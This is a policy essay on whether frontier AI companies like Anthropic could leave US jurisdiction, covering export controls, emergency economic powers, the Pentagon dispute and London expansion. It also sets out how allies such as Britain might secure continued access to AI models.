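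The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand a model. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the reversal was reported, that it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company that couldn't obey both that law and an American order would probably withdraw the model from Britain.

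### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Months before the June order, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use of its models. The company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," Amodei said on February 26, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud* (2026).

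In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that limits how other military suppliers can work with the company. A judge temporarily blocked the designation, and the Pentagon appealed. The case was still before the appeals court that spring, according to AI News.

British officials saw Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a chance to draw the company to London. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, the technology ministry drew up proposals for a larger London office and a dual listing, in which Anthropic would sell its shares in London as well as New York. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Amodei to promote the city as a stable base. City AM describes the letter as an invitation to move there, while Shehadi (2026), in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, describes it as encouragement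 to expand. Even with a larger office and a London listing, Anthropic would still have been subject to American law.

In April Anthropic announced London offices with room for 800 people, about four times its staff there, but kept its headquarters in San Francisco. Rowan Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British research institute, told Shehadi that the dispute might have sped up the decision and that the expansion could be a signal to Washington. She thought it would probably have happened within a few years anyway, because of London's researchers and Britain's lower corporate taxes.

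### Could a company leave the United States?

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that a frontier company probably couldn't leave even if it badly wanted to. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* considers a company that goes abroad to escape the American government's power over it. Such a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and trade secrets. The argument has four main premises:

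- The president can use export controls to stop the chips from leaving.
- He can use emergency powers to block the necessary payments and transfers.
- A company that left its American computing and finance behind would fall out of the race.
- The government would want to stop it.

The conclusion also matters for domestic politics, because a company that can't leave can't use the threat of leaving to fend off regulation.

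A company could still move from San Francisco to Texas, which needs no export license. Changing its legal address would also be easier than leaving entirely, but it would achieve little. In 2014 Burger King became part of a Canadian company while its headquarters staff stayed in Miami, where American officials could reach them as easily as before.

#### Export controls on chips

Sending a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns it. A frontier company couldn't move its chips abroad secretly. Redwood points out that smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions out of data centers that the government can easily watch.

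The Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about selling chips abroad. A commenter raised this as an objection on the forum copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, and the author called it fair evidence but only a weak reason to change the conclusion. Chip sales earn money for Nvidia and other American companies, and the government can stop them later. Bringing back a company that had left would be much harder.

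OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing power, so they couldn't ship those chips anywhere. A better plan would be to rent chips abroad, such as those planned for Abu Dhabi. Redwood answers that the company would still need new chips every year or two, and Washington could threaten any manufacturer that supplied them, because chip factories depend on American equipment and software. The United States did something similar to Huawei, which survived with the Chinese government's help and now makes its own AI chips. But Huawei's data center at Horinger is still tiny compared with Colossus 2, and a company that moved to London or Toronto would have much less help than Huawei had.

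#### Emergency powers over money and technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president must first declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but doesn't need a vote in Congress. Redwood thinks the Act would cover transfers of money and model weights.

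This premise has more legal weaknesses than Redwood allows. In early 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act didn't authorize Trump's tariffs. Redwood seems right to reply that tariffs are taxes, whereas the act is meant for blocking transactions. The act's exemption for "information or informational materials" is a harder problem. Federal judges relied partly on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a company could argue that model weights are information too. The company could also ask what foreign threat justifies stopping a move to Britain, although courts rarely question a president's declaration of an emergency.

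The June order makes these doubts less important. The government used export controls, and Anthropic obeyed within hours without going to court. A company might win such a case eventually, but it would lose customers and investors while it waited.

#### American computing and finance

A company's staff could try to start again abroad without its assets, since the government can't easily stop people from resigning and emigrating. Redwood doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete, because they would have no model weights, few chips, and no access to American investors or to any bank that wants to do business in the United States.

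Mistral is the closest thing to a test. Three researchers from Meta's and Google DeepMind's Paris offices founded it in 2023. It shows that a small team can leave an American company and build good models abroad without obstruction from Washington. But Mistral has stayed behind the leading American companies, which fits Redwood's view, and its founders didn't have to move because they were already in Paris.

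Raising money would be the bigger obstacle for a company of Anthropic's size. A company in open conflict with Washington would have to raise sums like Anthropic's $65 billion spring funding round from investors willing to lose access to American banks.

#### Political will

Redwood expects nearly everyone in Washington to support stopping a company from leaving. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have treated the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. The US government has pressured allies before, for example by making foreign banks report Americans' accounts and threatening European companies that traded with Iran.

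This premise is the hardest to test, because no frontier company has tried to leave. The Trump administration's actions suggest it would try to stop Anthropic from leaving, even though Trump has called the company's staff "leftwing nut jobs" and might be glad to see it go. The Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, and three months later the Commerce Department treated the company's models as too valuable or too dangerous for foreigners to use. Officials who apply that restriction even to British engineers are unlikely to let the company move to Britain.

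All four premises are convincing when applied to a sudden departure. I find Redwood's claim that Washington would also resist a slow one less convincing.

### Growing abroad a little at a time

Redwood expects a substantial backlash from the US government even if a company never announces a move and just keeps hiring more people in London every year. There is little sign of one so far, though Anthropic is making room for 800 people in London and OpenAI said in April that it would more than double its British workforce. The US government has no reason to object while the weights, most of the chips and the executives remain in the United States.

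For the same reason, an office abroad does little to make a company independent of the US government. Under the June order, Anthropic's non-American staff in London couldn't use the company's newest models. Such an office would keep the company running after an earthquake in San Francisco, but a letter from the US government could stop its work the evening it arrived.

Google DeepMind is the strongest counterexample. It started in London in 2010 and stayed there after Google bought it in 2014, which shows that frontier research can be done outside the United States. But DeepMind belongs to an American company and relies on that company's chips and money, so the American government has the same legal power over it as over Anthropic.

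In practice the hold may be weaker. An order like the one in June would lock many of the people who build Gemini out of their own model, and officials might hesitate to do Google that much damage. Britain would also have some influence, because since 2022 its ministers have been able to block some transfers of companies and technology on national security grounds, which could complicate moving DeepMind's work to California. A large foreign research center therefore gives its host country some protection, since neither government could cut off the other without hurting itself.

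### What an ally can do

Putting a few people in San Francisco is the cheapest measure. They can hire locally, hear about problems early and know whom to call when a model misbehaves. But a local office was not enough in September. AISI had one in the same city as Anthropic, and access returned only after a minister lobbied Washington. An ally therefore needs people in both San Francisco and Washington. It also needs a contact outside California, because an earthquake that cut off a company's staff would probably cut off the ally's local staff too.

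Hosting a second research center costs more, but it leaves skilled people in the country even if access to the models stops. The best example is Britain, which has DeepMind's headquarters and OpenAI's largest research hub outside the United States. An ally that offers tax breaks or help with visas should ask how many of the new staff will be researchers.

An ally can also build its own computing, though Britain's experience suggests this is difficult. In April OpenAI withdrew from a large data center project in northeastern England, citing energy costs and concerns about copyright law. Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips and well under 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The government's planned research lab has a budget of £40 million, while Anthropic raised more than 1,200 times that amount in its spring funding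 round.

Those resources are far too small to train a frontier model, but a country can run existing models with much less. If AISI's cyber results hold for other tasks, an ally that lost access to every American model could fall back on open-weight models that are four to seven months behind, as long as it had modest computing resources of its own. The US government can't switch off a model that an ally has already downloaded. But the two open-weight models in AISI's comparison were both Chinese, so a careful government would want to test them for hidden faults before using them in a hospital.

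The remaining measure is a contract with a company for guaranteed access. This would help against price rises or a shortage of computing, but it wouldn't have helped in June, when Anthropic had to cut off paying customers along with everyone else. An ally could ask to keep a copy of the weights in its own guarded data center, but that would be an export that needs American permission, and it would give thieves another copy to steal.

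An ally therefore needs the promise to come from the American government. Britain has sought such a promise before. It sent scientists to Los Alamos and had a wartime agreement with the United States to share atomic research, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and got a lasting agreement on nuclear cooperation in 1958. Britain's program may not fully explain that agreement, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also made the American government more willing to cooperate. Still, the United States signed once Britain had something to offer in return. In AI, Britain's best offers are probably AISI's testers and the researchers in London.
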